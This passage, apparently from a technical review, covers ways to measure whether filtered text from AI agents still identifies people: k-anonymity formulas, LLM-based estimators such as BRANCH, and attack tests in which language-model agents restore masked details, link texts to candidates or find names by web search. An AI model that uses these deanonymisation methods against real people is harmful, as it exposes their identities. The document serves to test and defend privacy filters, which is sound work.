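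Correctness: κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

As before, n is the population and p is the probability that a random member fits all the details. Uniqueness is the probability that none of the other n − 1 people fits them. Golle calculates it the same way, with p equal to 1/365 for people of the same sex and age.

Correctness is the probability that a reader who finds a match has found the right person. If T others fit, a random choice among all T + 1 people is right with probability 1 / (T + 1). T varies by chance, so the formula averages over its possible values:

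κ = Σ C(n−1, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(n−1−t) / (t + 1), for t from 0 to n − 1

Since C(n−1, t) / (t + 1) equals C(n, t+1) / n, the sum becomes 1 / (n × p) times the probability that at least one of n people fits. That probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the shorter formula.

If the filter masks only the occupation, n is 10,000 and p is 1/29,200, so n × p is 0.342 and (1 − p)^n is 0.710. Uniqueness is then 71 per cent, and correctness is (1 − 0.710) / 0.342, or 85 per cent. Correctness falls to 5 per cent if the filter masks only the birthdate, and to 4.3 per cent if it masks only the ZIP code. A reader's chance of naming the right person therefore varies by a factor of 20, depending on which detail the filter masks.

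Rocher and colleagues applied the formulas to Governor Weld. From his ZIP code, birthdate and sex, they estimated a 58 per cent chance that he was unique and a 77 per cent chance that Sweeney's match was correct. The voter list had shown only one match, but an unregistered man could have had the same details. If the medical records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance that the match was correct would have risen to 99.8 per cent.

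"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" estimates p, the probability that a random person fits a set of details, from a sample of records, without assuming that the details are independent. It uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that fits the distribution of each attribute separately and then the correlation between each pair. The paper tests the model on 210 populations built from five sources, including US census records, a leaked Turkish population register and several surveys. When the model was trained on 1 per cent of a population, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. Of the people it rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique, about 7 per cent were not.

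The paper's best-known claim is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset. That figure is extrapolated from a calculation for Massachusetts, though with so many attributes the result would probably be similar elsewhere.

The formula also weakens a common defence of anonymised data. Rocher and colleagues imagine an insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record that fits an employee's sex, birthdate, ZIP code and cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers left out, but most of them don't fit the description. The chance that the employer has matched the record to the wrong person depends only on the few who might.

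Krčo and colleagues use the correctness formula in their benchmark, RAT-Bench, to convert the details an attacker recovers into a re-identification risk. The formula suits the benchmark because its texts contain attributes that the census records. Someone scoring a real draft may find no dataset that includes both birthdates and, say, membership of a local choir.

### Thresholds in use

Deciding whether a filter has succeeded requires a threshold for the count. Krčo and colleagues treat a person as re-identified if the estimated number of people who share the details is below five. They cite recommendations for this threshold (k = 5) from bodies including NHS England and Singapore's data protection commission. In a group of five, a random guess is right one time in five, a risk of 0.2. This makes the threshold easy to explain, but there is no mathematical reason to choose five over four or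 ten.

An average k of 5 gives about a 0.25 chance of a correct guess, rather than 0.2, because the number of other people who fit averages four but is sometimes zero or one. To bring the risk down to 0.2, a scorer who works with averages needs about five others, or a k of 6.

Humanitarian organisations use stricter limits. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, runs a public platform for data such as surveys of people in disaster areas. *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019), a guidance note from its Centre for Humanitarian Data, describes a risk of 5 per cent or lower as acceptable. A footnote adds that the centre had recently lowered its default to 3 per cent, which is also the current limit in the centre's *Read the Assessment Results*. The centre sets a lower limit for conflicts than for natural disasters, presumably because identification can put someone in greater danger in a conflict.

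If the limit applied to one person, 5 per cent would require a k of at least 20, and 3 per cent would require at least 34. In the worked example, masking the ZIP code or the birthdate would easily meet the k = 5 standard, barely meet the old OCHA limit, and fail the current one.

OCHA's figure is usually an average over a dataset, though, and the centre warns that it can hide a few people at high risk. Suppose 20 people in a survey of 1,000 are certain to be identified and the other 980 each have a 1 per cent risk. The average is 2.98 per cent, so the dataset passes. Pouye and Sahlu say the platform's team also checks individual scores for this reason. Anyone who averages risk over a set of filtered drafts needs the same check.

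The Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 kinds of identifier that a hospital or insurer must remove before it can treat data as de-identified. According to the text that InstaCode Institute reproduces, the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people; otherwise they become 000. Dates must be reduced to the year. Sex, ethnicity and any age under 90 may remain. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains that such fixed rules are meant to offer a simple and definitive method that requires little judgement.

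The 20,000 is the population of the area, not k. In an area just above the limit, about 250 people share a birth year, and an occupation held by one in 500 would leave 0.5 others on average. By the correctness formula, a match would be right 79 per cent of the time, even though the ZIP code and the date both follow the rule. Alternatively, HIPAA allows an expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small. That test is closer to measuring k, but the law leaves the expert to decide what "very small" means.

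### Objections to k

Hiding a person in a group doesn't always hide the facts about them. In Sweeney's table of 11 patients, the two black women born in 1965 both have hypertension, and the two white men born in 1967 both have chest pain. A reader who knows that a patient fits one of these descriptions learns the diagnosis without working out which row is the patient's. The Centre for Humanitarian Data calls this attribute disclosure, as opposed to identity disclosure.

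To deal with this, researchers have proposed stricter conditions for tables. In its simplest form, l-diversity requires every group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive fact. But a group with nine cases of HIV and one of flu would pass with l = 2, even though a reader could be 90 per cent sure that any given member has HIV. Under t-closeness, the mix of values in each group must also be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

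L-diversity and t-closeness are hard to apply to a text about one person, because it has no other rows to compare. The objection to plain k is also weaker there. If a post says that a veterinary nurse born on a certain day is in debt, and 24 people fit, readers learn nothing about the finances of the other 23. Zheng and colleagues chose plain k over both conditions for online posts because it is easy to interpret and doesn't require a database of everyone who might fit. But plain k fails for statements about groups. "All three nurses at the surgery tested positive" has a k of 3 and still discloses each nurse's result.

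A more serious difficulty is that a reader may know things the scorer left out. Sweeney assumes that the data holder can recognise every detail that also appears in outside sources, and accepts that the data will be less anonymous than intended if the holder gets this wrong. She suggests that policies and contracts can help, but an agent's public post reaches people who have signed no contract. One extra fact can be enough to identify someone. If 23 other people fit the description and the reader also knows something about the person that is true of one in 100 people, the expected number of others who fit drops to 0.23.

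The extra fact may come from the agent's own earlier posts. Sweeney shows that a reader can single people out by joining two tables on a shared column, even if each table is k-anonymous. A bug tracker could have the same problem if one post gives the ZIP code of the person who reported fault 4127 and another gives that person's birthdate and occupation. About 10,000 people fit the first post and 24 fit the second, but almost certainly only one person fits both.

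Repeated updates about one person add up in the same way. El Emam and colleagues found that a single postcode made almost nobody in Montreal unique, but people's postcodes from two different years made 17 per cent of them unique, and postcodes from 11 years made 43 per cent unique. A scorer who tests each draft separately will miss this increase in risk.

Readers may also know less than the scorer assumes. Zheng and colleagues stress that k = 1 means someone who already knows these details about the person, such as a close friend, could recognise them. It doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could name the person, because few public databases record such details. A low k therefore shows that a description is distinctive, but how hard it is to find the person depends on the sources a reader can search.

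Finally, k depends on the population. After a filter masks the ZIP code, 23 other people in the United States share the person's birthdate and occupation, compared with about 550 in a world of eight billion. A reader of the fault report also knows that the person uses the booking website. If the site has 200,000 customers, all in the United States and typical of its population, the expected number of other customers with the same birthdate and occupation is 0.014. A stranger can't search the customer list, so the national figure may be fair for most readers. An employee with access to the list, however, would need only the birthdate and occupation to find the person.

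A scorer can answer this objection by stating the population used for each k and choosing the smallest population that a likely reader could tell the person belongs to. For the fault report, that might be the website's customers if its staff read the tracker. If the scorer counted matches across the whole country instead, the filter would seem to have hidden someone whom a colleague in customer support could identify with a single search.

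## Estimating the number of matching people from free text

A scorer who wants to count the people who fit a postcode, a birthdate and an occupation needs a rate for each detail, and most of these rates are in official tables. Free text is harder to match to a table. Someone who writes "I'm done with landlords" may have bought a home or moved back in with parents, so the phrase fits no single row in a housing table. Details also depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues describe a post whose writer is autistic and has social anxiety. About 10 per cent of people have social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50 per cent, so multiplying the two general rates would make k, the estimated number of matching people, five times too small. For some details, such as two past knee injuries, there may be no published rate.

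Their method, BRANCH, uses a language model to interpret the details, decide how they depend on each other and estimate the missing rates.

### How BRANCH builds an estimate

Suppose an agent is about to post this sentence about a customer in an invented city:

> The fault affects a veterinary nurse in Northbridge who is on maternity leave and glad to be done with landlords.

BRANCH works in six steps:

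1. **Select the details.** The model picks those that someone could plausibly estimate from statistics. Here they are the city, the occupation, the maternity leave and the housing.
2. **Order them.** Places come first, broad traits come before narrow ones, and causes come before effects. The order also depends on which figures exist. For instance, it is easier to find the share of technology workers who are women than the share of women who work in technology.
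3. **Choose the dependencies.** For each detail, the model decides which earlier ones would noticeably change its probability. This produces a Bayesian network, a map of which details depend on which. Maternity leave depends on occupation here, because the rate is higher in a profession with many young women. Housing depends only on the city.
4. **Write a query for each probability.** An example is "percentage of veterinary nurses who are on maternity leave". The model splits "done with landlords" into two queries, one for people who own a home and one for people who live with their parents.
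5. **Estimate the answers.** The model relies on what it learned in training. If it reports low confidence in an answer, it simplifies the query, for instance by dropping a condition, and tries again.
6. **Multiply.** A short program combines the answers into k.

With invented figures, the calculation for Northbridge looks like this:

| Query | Answer | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Population of Northbridge | 500,000 | 500,000 |
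| Share of residents who are veterinary nurses | 1 in 2,000 | 250 |
| Share of veterinary nurses on maternity leave | 4% | 10 |
| Share of residents who own a home or live with parents | 50% + 10% | 6 |

The estimated k is 6. If the model had ignored the link between occupation and maternity leave, it might have used the rate for all residents, say 0.5 per cent. The estimate would then have been 0.75, and the customer would have looked unique.

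Zheng and colleagues measured how much the dependencies matter by changing that step alone. With GPT-4o, 67 per cent of BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of a reference value. The share fell to 55 per cent when they treated all details as independent, and to 63 per cent when they made each detail depend on every earlier one. The fully dependent version is more faithful in theory, but its queries are so specific that the model can't answer them well.

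Web search barely improved accuracy. The best search system raised it by less than half a percentage point, and for 71 per cent of the queries GPT-4o found no evidence in the first ten search results. Search results could also mislead the model. In one case, it mistook the share of women who had experienced domestic violence in the past year, 1.3 per cent, for the share who had ever experienced it, which is between 25 and 30 per cent.

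### Results against human estimates

The team collected 220 documents: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones and 40 conversations between users and a chatbot. Annotators marked the personal details, built a network by hand for each text, looked up the rates and calculated a reference k. To check this procedure, they applied it to 100 groups of known size, such as the government workers in a city, and their estimates were off by 22 per cent on average. Official sources already count such groups, so the reference values for Reddit posts are probably less exact.

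The team used 100 of the documents for training and 14 for validation. The published scores come from the other 106, for which the annotators had made 230 reference estimates. The table compares BRANCH with ordinary step-by-step reasoning by the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Method | Within a factor of five | k more than five times too high | Average log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.1% | 24.3% | 2.81 |
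| BRANCH | 72.6% | 12.2% | 1.99 |

An estimate of k, the number of matching people, that is too high understates the risk. The paper's headline comparison for this error, 12 per cent against 28 per cent, averages the step-by-step results of o3-mini and GPT-4o. In one of the worst cases, o3-mini's step-by-step estimate was 2.5 million for a post that fitted only one person.

BRANCH comes fairly close to human agreement, since two annotators' estimates for the same text were within a factor of five of each other 79 per cent of the time. But the test was easier than an outbound filter's task, because the models received the list of details that humans had marked. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step without that list, its accuracy dropped from over 55 per cent to just under 50. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better at finding details and recalling statistics.

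The variation between repeated runs of BRANCH gives some indication of when to trust its estimates. Zheng and colleagues ran it five times on each Reddit test post with GPT-4o and averaged the estimates. The average was within a factor of five of the reference 86 per cent of the time when the runs varied less than usual, and 49 per cent of the time when they varied more.

### Reading the log error and k = 1

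The log error measures how many times too high or too low an estimate is:

Log error = |log₂(estimated k) − log₂(reference k)|

An error of 1 means that the estimate is off by a factor of two, and an error of 2 means a factor of four. BRANCH's average error is 1.99, so its estimates are typically off by a factor of four, compared with a factor of seven for step-by-step reasoning. Because the error is logarithmic, a miss of the same number of people counts for more when the group is small. Overestimating by 98 people gives an error of 5.6 when the true value is 2, but almost none when it is a million.

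The measure ignores the direction of the error. Estimating 32 for a text that fits one person and estimating 1 for a text that fits 32 people both give an error of 5, but only the first mistake could lead a filter to publish something dangerous. The factor-of-five measure has a similar weakness near a threshold. If the true k is 4, an estimate of 20 counts as accurate, although it puts the text on the wrong side of the common limit of k = 5.

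The estimates also assume a reader who already knows these details about the person, so a k of 1 doesn't mean a stranger could name the person. Zheng and colleagues leave estimates for strangers, or for particular readers such as a co-worker, to future work.

### A cheaper version and its fallback

BRANCH needs several model calls for every text. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) built a version that uses less compute. This version is for a system in which a small model on the user's computer rewrites each query before sending it to a stronger remote model. They wanted to adjust the small model's instructions so that the rewritten queries would get good answers and match many people.

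Their version sorts the details into a few groups and treats those that enter together as independent of each other. It also stores the answers to statistical queries and reuses them when a new query is nearly identical. If the model, GPT-5-mini, lacks the information to estimate a starting population, the program uses 400 million, a figure for the number of English speakers. It then converts k to a score between 0 and 1:

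Score = log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

A k of 1 scores 0, a k of 5 scores 0.08, and a k of 1,000 scores 0.35. This scale is a questionable target for privacy because raising k from 1 to 5 adds only 0.08, while raising it from one million to 400 million adds 0.30, even though the person was already well hidden at one million.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the estimates against real population statistics. Their only check was that queries with more personal details tended to get a lower k (a rank correlation of −0.40), which they note is true almost by construction. They argue that treating details as independent errs on the safe side because it makes k too low, but it does so only for details that tend to occur together, such as autism and social anxiety.

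The fallback is a more serious problem because it treats missing information as evidence of safety. Suppose a draft describes "the person who won last year's scarecrow contest in the village". No official statistic covers the contest, so the program may find nothing to estimate and return 400 million for a description that fits one person. The instructions for finding details make this more likely, because they limit the model to details that official statistics could cover and exclude unique identifiers such as full addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. A text whose only personal detail is an email address could therefore get a perfect score.

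The published results suggest that this happens in practice. After Li and colleagues adjusted the instructions for one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, its rewritten queries passed on 67 per cent of the listed personal details, up from 35 per cent. The average k score was still 0.89, which corresponds to a typical k of about 49 million. They suggest that frequent fallbacks may explain why the scores were so high and changed so little, but they did not measure how often the program fell back. Because they also measured leaked identifiers separately, readers of the paper can see a conflict that the k score alone would not reveal.

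A safer program would return "no estimate" in such cases, and anyone reporting average k should state how often that happened. BRANCH has a milder form of the same fault. About a fifth of its wrong estimates with o3-mini arose because the model selected too few details, and leaving out a detail can only make the group look larger.

### Risk indicators for single spans

Other methods are meant to find the risky details in a text without counting people. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) compares five such indicators on the court cases in TAB and on Wikipedia biographies. Each indicator selects which of the marked details to mask, and the paper scores these choices against those of human annotators.

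- **Model probability:** a language model predicts the hidden detail from the rest of the text. The indicator treats surprising details, such as a case number, as risky.
- **Span classification:** a trained model also considers the wording of the detail itself.
- **Perturbation:** the program masks one detail and measures how much harder another becomes to predict. In a biography of Michael Linder, for example, "American" is harder to predict once "television producer" is gone.
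- **Sequence labelling:** a model trained on human masking decisions reads the detail in its context.
- **Web search:** the program searches for the person's name and for the detail separately. It marks the detail as risky if the two searches return a page in common. A variant uses the number of search results instead.

These are the results on TAB when the indicators received all the details that humans had marked:

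| Indicator | Precision | Recall, direct | Recall, quasi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every detail | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model probability | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Span classification | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Perturbation | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequence labelling | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Web search, shared pages | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Web search, number of results | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Perturbation is the only indicator designed to measure how details combine, but it did no better than masking everything. Searching for shared pages was precise and gives a reviewer a page to inspect, but it missed 99 per cent of quasi-identifiers. Papadopoulou and colleagues searched for one detail at a time to limit the number of searches, but a search for "veterinary nurse" alone is unlikely to return a page about one particular nurse. Searching for combinations would find more, but a text with ten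 details would need 45 searches to cover every pair and another 120 to cover every set of three.

Sequence labelling gave the best balance, but it needs many annotated texts of the same kind, which few developers have. Its score also measures only how well it copies human masking decisions, and the annotators often disagreed about those.

None of these indicators can replace an estimate of k. A detail that is easy to predict may still be rare. In a report about a broken lamp at a lighthouse, a model could easily predict the words "lighthouse keeper", although very few people have that job. The indicators are more useful for suggesting what to mask once an estimate of k has shown that a text is risky.

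### Scores, live rules and warnings

An estimate of k is most defensible when used to compare filters. If a tester runs two filters on the same few hundred drafts, with the same model and stored answers, many errors will affect both filters equally. The tester can then report the share of drafts with an estimated k below 5 before and after filtering. Random errors partly average out over many drafts, but the error from a fallback to 400 million doesn't, because it always makes the text look safer. Human counts for a sample of the drafts would show how far to trust the other estimates.

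Using the estimate as a live rule is riskier, because the filter has to be right about each draft. One precaution is to leave a margin. Estimates are often off by a factor of up to five, so a filter that aims for k = 5 could hold back any draft with an estimate below 25, including the Northbridge post, with its estimate of 6. Some dangerous drafts would still get through. In BRANCH's test, a little under 4 per cent of all estimates were both for texts that fitted fewer than ten people and more than five times too high. The rate that matters for a filter is the rate among those texts alone, which must be higher. For most of these errors, the estimates varied widely between runs, so holding drafts on which the runs disagree should catch many of them, though the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

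It is therefore reasonable to hold a draft when the estimate is low, but a high estimate isn't enough to approve one. The filter should check separately for direct identifiers and hold any draft it has no estimate for.

A simpler live rule avoids estimation. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal details in chatbot queries with invented ones. It has a list of ten risky combinations of details, one of which is ZIP code, birthdate and gender. When a query contains a listed combination, the program warns the user and replaces every detail in it. Such a rule is quick and gives the same result each time, but it misses combinations that aren't on the list and applies to listed ones even when they are harmless.

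To screen new texts with a statistical guarantee, a publisher needs test texts whose subjects are known. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) start with an attacker, a program that assigns each person in a list of candidates a probability of being the subject. For each test text, they add up the probabilities, starting with the most likely candidate, until they reach the right person. With 99 test texts and a target of 90 per cent, they use the 90th smallest total as the cutoff. For a new text, the method returns every candidate whose running total is within the cutoff, and this group includes the right person at least 90 per cent of the time on average. A publisher can then hold back any text whose group is too small.

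The guarantee covers only the attacker and candidate list used in the test, and only if new texts resemble the test texts. Huang and colleagues say that any change to the filter, the model or its instructions requires a new calibration. An attacker may also consider one person in a group of 50 far more likely than the others, so a guess can have a better than one in 50 chance of being right. The method suits an organisation that publishes many similar texts about people on a known list, such as patients, but an agent that writes about anyone on the open web has no such list.

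When a person reviews drafts, the estimate can serve as a warning. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character receives an estimate of k before posting, and asked them to write what would happen next. The character became more aware of the risk in 98 of the 132 responses, but also felt anxious or distressed in 63 of those. These are imagined reactions to someone else's post, so they are weak evidence of what a reviewer would do.

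The study is more useful on how to word a warning. One participant read a k of 20 as a one in 20 chance of being identified and described the character as relieved. In the warning as the participant quoted it, the details matched "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide", which would be 400 million people. "About 20 people in the world fit this description" would have been much clearer.

Krsek and colleagues also recommend explaining how the program reached the number and suggesting a way to reduce the risk. For the Northbridge post, a warning could show that about six people fit and list the four details behind the estimate. It could also show that removing the city would raise the number to about 720, if the country has 60 million people and the same rates apply nationwide.

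## Testing filtered text with an attacker

An estimate of k shows how many people fit a description, but not whether a reader could find any of them. A more direct test is to give the filtered text to an attacker, a person or model that tries to recover the missing details or the subject's name, and count how often the attacker succeeds. The tester has to know the right answers, but doesn't need a complete list of marked details or any population statistics.

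Most recent tests use a language model as the attacker. They differ in what the attacker receives and what it has to find:

| Test | Input | Output | Success | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The filtered text | Guesses at details such as age or occupation | A guess matches the true value | Whether the details together fit one person |
| Linkage | The filtered text and a list of candidates, with information about each | One candidate, or no answer | The candidate is the right person | People who aren't on the list, and the work of compiling it |
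| Web search | The filtered text and a search tool | A name, or no answer | The name is right | Readers who know the person, and sources that the tool can't reach |

Suppose a filter has removed the name and email address from the fault report about Robin Ashdown. In an attribute test, the attacker might have to guess the person's city, which it could infer from the postcode. In a linkage test, it might receive the booking website's customer list. In a web-search test, it would have to find Ashdown's name by itself.

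Web search is the most realistic test for a public post, because most strangers who read it have no list of candidates. It is also the hardest to repeat exactly, since search results change and the tester can't see how the search engine ranks them.

### Guessing details and restoring masked words

*AgentDoxx* cites 2024 work by Staab and colleagues, which showed that language models can infer someone's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across several messages. To test a filter this way, you ask a language model acting as the attacker the same questions about each text before and after filtering, then compare its accuracy. This can expose details that no annotator marked, such as an occupation that the text only implies.

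Correctly guessing a person's sex and country of residence may do little harm, since millions of people share both. The score also covers only the details the tester asked about. If a post describes the winner of a village scarecrow contest, an attacker could get the winner's age, sex and occupation wrong even though people in the village could identify the winner from the post.

In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a model restore the masked words. They tested this attack on the 127 test cases in TAB, the benchmark of human-rights judgments. For each masked span, a program finds relevant passages in a library of documents, and a small language model, Qwen3 4B, uses them to guess the missing words. The program inserts the guess before moving to another span, so a correct guess can help with later ones. Because a wrong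 guess can also mislead the model, they ran the attack with the spans in several orders and combined the answers in a weighted vote.

They compared two levels of background knowledge. The library for general knowledge held court summaries, legal reports and synthetic articles about the cases. In the worst case, the attacker could consult the original judgments. It restored these shares of the masked spans exactly:

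| Background knowledge | Version of the model | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Standard | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| General | Reasoning | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| Original judgments | Standard | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Original judgments | Reasoning | 81.5% | 55.2% |

The reasoning model restored 12 times as many direct identifiers from the same masked texts when it had the original judgments. An attack result therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knew. With general knowledge, the model was better at restoring quasi-identifiers than direct identifiers, presumably because context often suggests a year or a country but seldom a name or a case number.

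The worst case is realistic for a court that publishes a masked judgment while the original is still online, and for an agent that summarises a public web page, because a reader may find the page. If an agent writes about a private support request, a stranger has no original to consult, so the general figures are closer. Even those may be somewhat high, since a model wrote the synthetic articles from the original cases, but a larger attacker than Qwen3 4B would probably restore more.

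In this test, the attacker succeeds when it recovers a masked span, even if that doesn't identify the person. Restoring an applicant's nationality counts as a success, although it identifies nobody. The score also doesn't measure whether a reader can identify the applicant from the unmasked facts of the case.

### Linking a text to a list of candidates

A linkage test measures identification directly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In the new version, a language model summarises what each set of posts reveals about its writer, and a program finds the most similar candidates. A model then compares the best few in detail, and the attack returns a match only if its confidence is high enough.

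Such studies report the attacker's recall (the share of people it correctly identifies) and its precision (the share of its answers that are correct). Higher attacker recall means the filter protects fewer people.

Lermen and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of pairs: accounts on the technology forum Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles, Reddit users' posts in different film communities, and the earlier and later halves of a Reddit user's history. Their best result was 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision, while the best method without a language model had close to zero recall. At 99 per cent precision, they matched 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, from a pool of 89,000 users according to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*. Without the detailed comparison of the best candidates, recall was 4.4 per cent.

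Recall at 99 per cent precision was 2.8 per cent for users of the film communities. Years of comments on a technology forum probably reveal far more about a career than film discussions do, and a single post by an agent may reveal less than either. These rates therefore cannot replace a test on the agent's own drafts.

The result also depends on the list of candidates. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with 10,000. In most of the experiments, the list always included the right person, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Suppose an attacker with 45.1 per cent recall and 99 per cent precision processes 10,000 texts, and only 100 of their subjects are on its list. It correctly identifies about 45 of those 100 and makes about 0.46 wrong matches. If it makes wrong matches at the same rate for the 9,900 people who aren't on the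 list, it adds about 45 more, and its precision drops to about 50 per cent. A tester can check for this by including texts whose subjects are missing from the list.

### Finding a name with web search

Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent access to the web. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised each user's posts, and removed names, account handles and other unique identifiers from the summaries. The agent identified 226 of the 338 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

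The removal step worked like a filter aimed only at direct identifiers. It deliberately left in institutions, interests and even the names of people connected to the user, so the 67 per cent result shows how much those details can reveal in a long history. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their real names may not have cared about anonymity. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent's recall was between 25 and 52 per cent.

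They then tried the agent on people whose identities they didn't know, using redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of its interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly. The team had to judge the matches by hand, and rejected two others because the transcript contradicted the scientist's public profile. *AgentDoxx* extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which cover many occupations, and found 43 matches that passed its checks, or 3.4 per cent. The share was much higher among the 33 scientists, probably because a description of published research is easy to search for.

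*AgentDoxx* builds interviews around known people, so the correct answers are known. Its 822 subjects had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview for each subject, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could tell these interviews from real ones about half the time, no better than chance. The five strongest attackers named between 47 and 48 per cent of the subjects, with search results from the original forum blocked.

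Once the right person appeared in the search results, the attackers named them 91 per cent of the time, so most failures occurred because the search never found that person. This suggests that a filter helps most by removing the details that lead a search to the right page, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. The subjects all had public web pages, so the rates would be lower for people with little about them online.

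Web-search tests can also expose a weakness in filters that replace details with invented ones. In a smaller comparison, *AgentDoxx* uses 143 interviews whose subjects at least one attacker had identified. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75 to 34 per cent, but several attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

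### The cost of investigating a candidate

Paleka and colleagues built an agent that matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. It starts with a person's name and enough information to rule out namesakes, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. Its results therefore can't show how often a reader could identify someone from a filtered text. They are more useful for estimating what an attacker can learn about a candidate and how much that would cost.

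Three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators, who could use their usual databases and AI tools, answered 55 per cent correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of 284 dollars per investigation. The agent reached the same score for 16 dollars and 78 per cent for 70 dollars. It also answered 15 questions that no investigator solved. The sample was small, and the rules limited the investigators to online work, although they would normally interview people and visit places.

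At these prices, an author is less protected by having the same details as a few other people. Suppose a filtered post fits 24 people and a reader can list them. At 16 dollars each, an agent could investigate all 24 for 384 dollars and look for the one whose life matches the rest of the post. Getting the list may be the harder part, but a colleague or a customer support worker might already have one.

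Planting false information may not help much either. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes an experiment in which the team put false claims about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent concluded that someone was deliberately obscuring the facts, and the invented girlfriend raised its costs by only 5 per cent.

### Motivated intruder tests and human testers

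In a motivated intruder test, a team acts as an outsider trying to identify people in a dataset by realistic means. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, ran one on Google searches. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share such data with rival search engines, and the European Commission had specified how to anonymise it.

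The team picked 98,501 people who had taken part in public activities such as conferences and sports events. They compiled a profile of each from public sources and looked for that person's searches in the data. Google's staff then checked the suspected matches. The team correctly identified about 93 people (0.094 per cent). Each match took three hours and cost 105 euros on average.

The team had set a limit of 0.47 per cent before the test, and the data passed overall, although one region exceeded the limit. An attack can be cheap even when its success rate is low. d'Entremont and colleagues say that 105 euros would not realistically deter anyone, so a tester should report the cost of an attack as well as its success rate.

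The limit of 0.47 per cent also doesn't suit a public post. The paper separates risk into two parts:

R = P(A) × P(D | A)

P(A) is the probability that someone attempts an attack, and P(D | A) is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Contracts and security rules for the companies that receive the search data can reduce P(A), and the team accounted for these controls when it set the limit. A public post has no such controls, so its protection depends almost entirely on P(D | A), which an attack on filtered text measures.

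Another difference is that the team started with named people and looked for their records, while someone who reads an agent's post starts with the text and looks for a name. When the team tried the second approach, starting with rare characteristics in the searches, it found few matches, though it says a more focused effort might do better.

The test didn't check how well software removes direct identifiers from the searches. The team assumed recall of at least 88 per cent and recommends 97.6 per cent. An intruder test therefore can't replace a separate measurement of recall on direct identifiers.

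Human testers are most useful for checking matches and supplying knowledge that isn't online. Even a confident match can be wrong, and d'Entremont and colleagues warn that unverified matches can mislead. Antipov reports that almost 97 per cent of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. In one case, the agent found a Facebook page for a family's cat and identified the cat as a volunteer's sister.

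People who know the setting can also recognise someone without searching. d'Entremont and colleagues count this accidental recognition as a form of attack. A web agent can't find out which veterinary nurse in Northbridge is on maternity leave if nobody has posted about it, but colleagues at the surgery would know. If the subject agrees, a tester could show the filtered post to a few people who know them. But human testers take several hours per match, so they can cover far fewer texts than a model can.

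### Passages in the person's own words

Writing style can identify someone even when the content doesn't. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the username behind 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

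Success depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it said it didn't know at all.

This rarely matters for a post that an agent writes in its own words, because the style isn't the subject's. The risk arises mainly when the agent quotes the person, such as by pasting a customer's email into a bug report. A filter that looks for names and numbers would leave the rest of the quotation intact. Robin Ashdown, unless widely published online, would probably be safe from this attack, but a well-known blogger who reported the same fault might not be.

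Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI gave only partial protection, so paraphrasing may not remove all the risk. If the quoted words are already public, a reader can search for the phrase without needing to recognise the style.

### Attackers that refuse

A model may refuse to identify someone because its developer trained it to protect privacy. If the tester counts the refusal as a failed attack, they wrongly credit the filter with preventing the identification.

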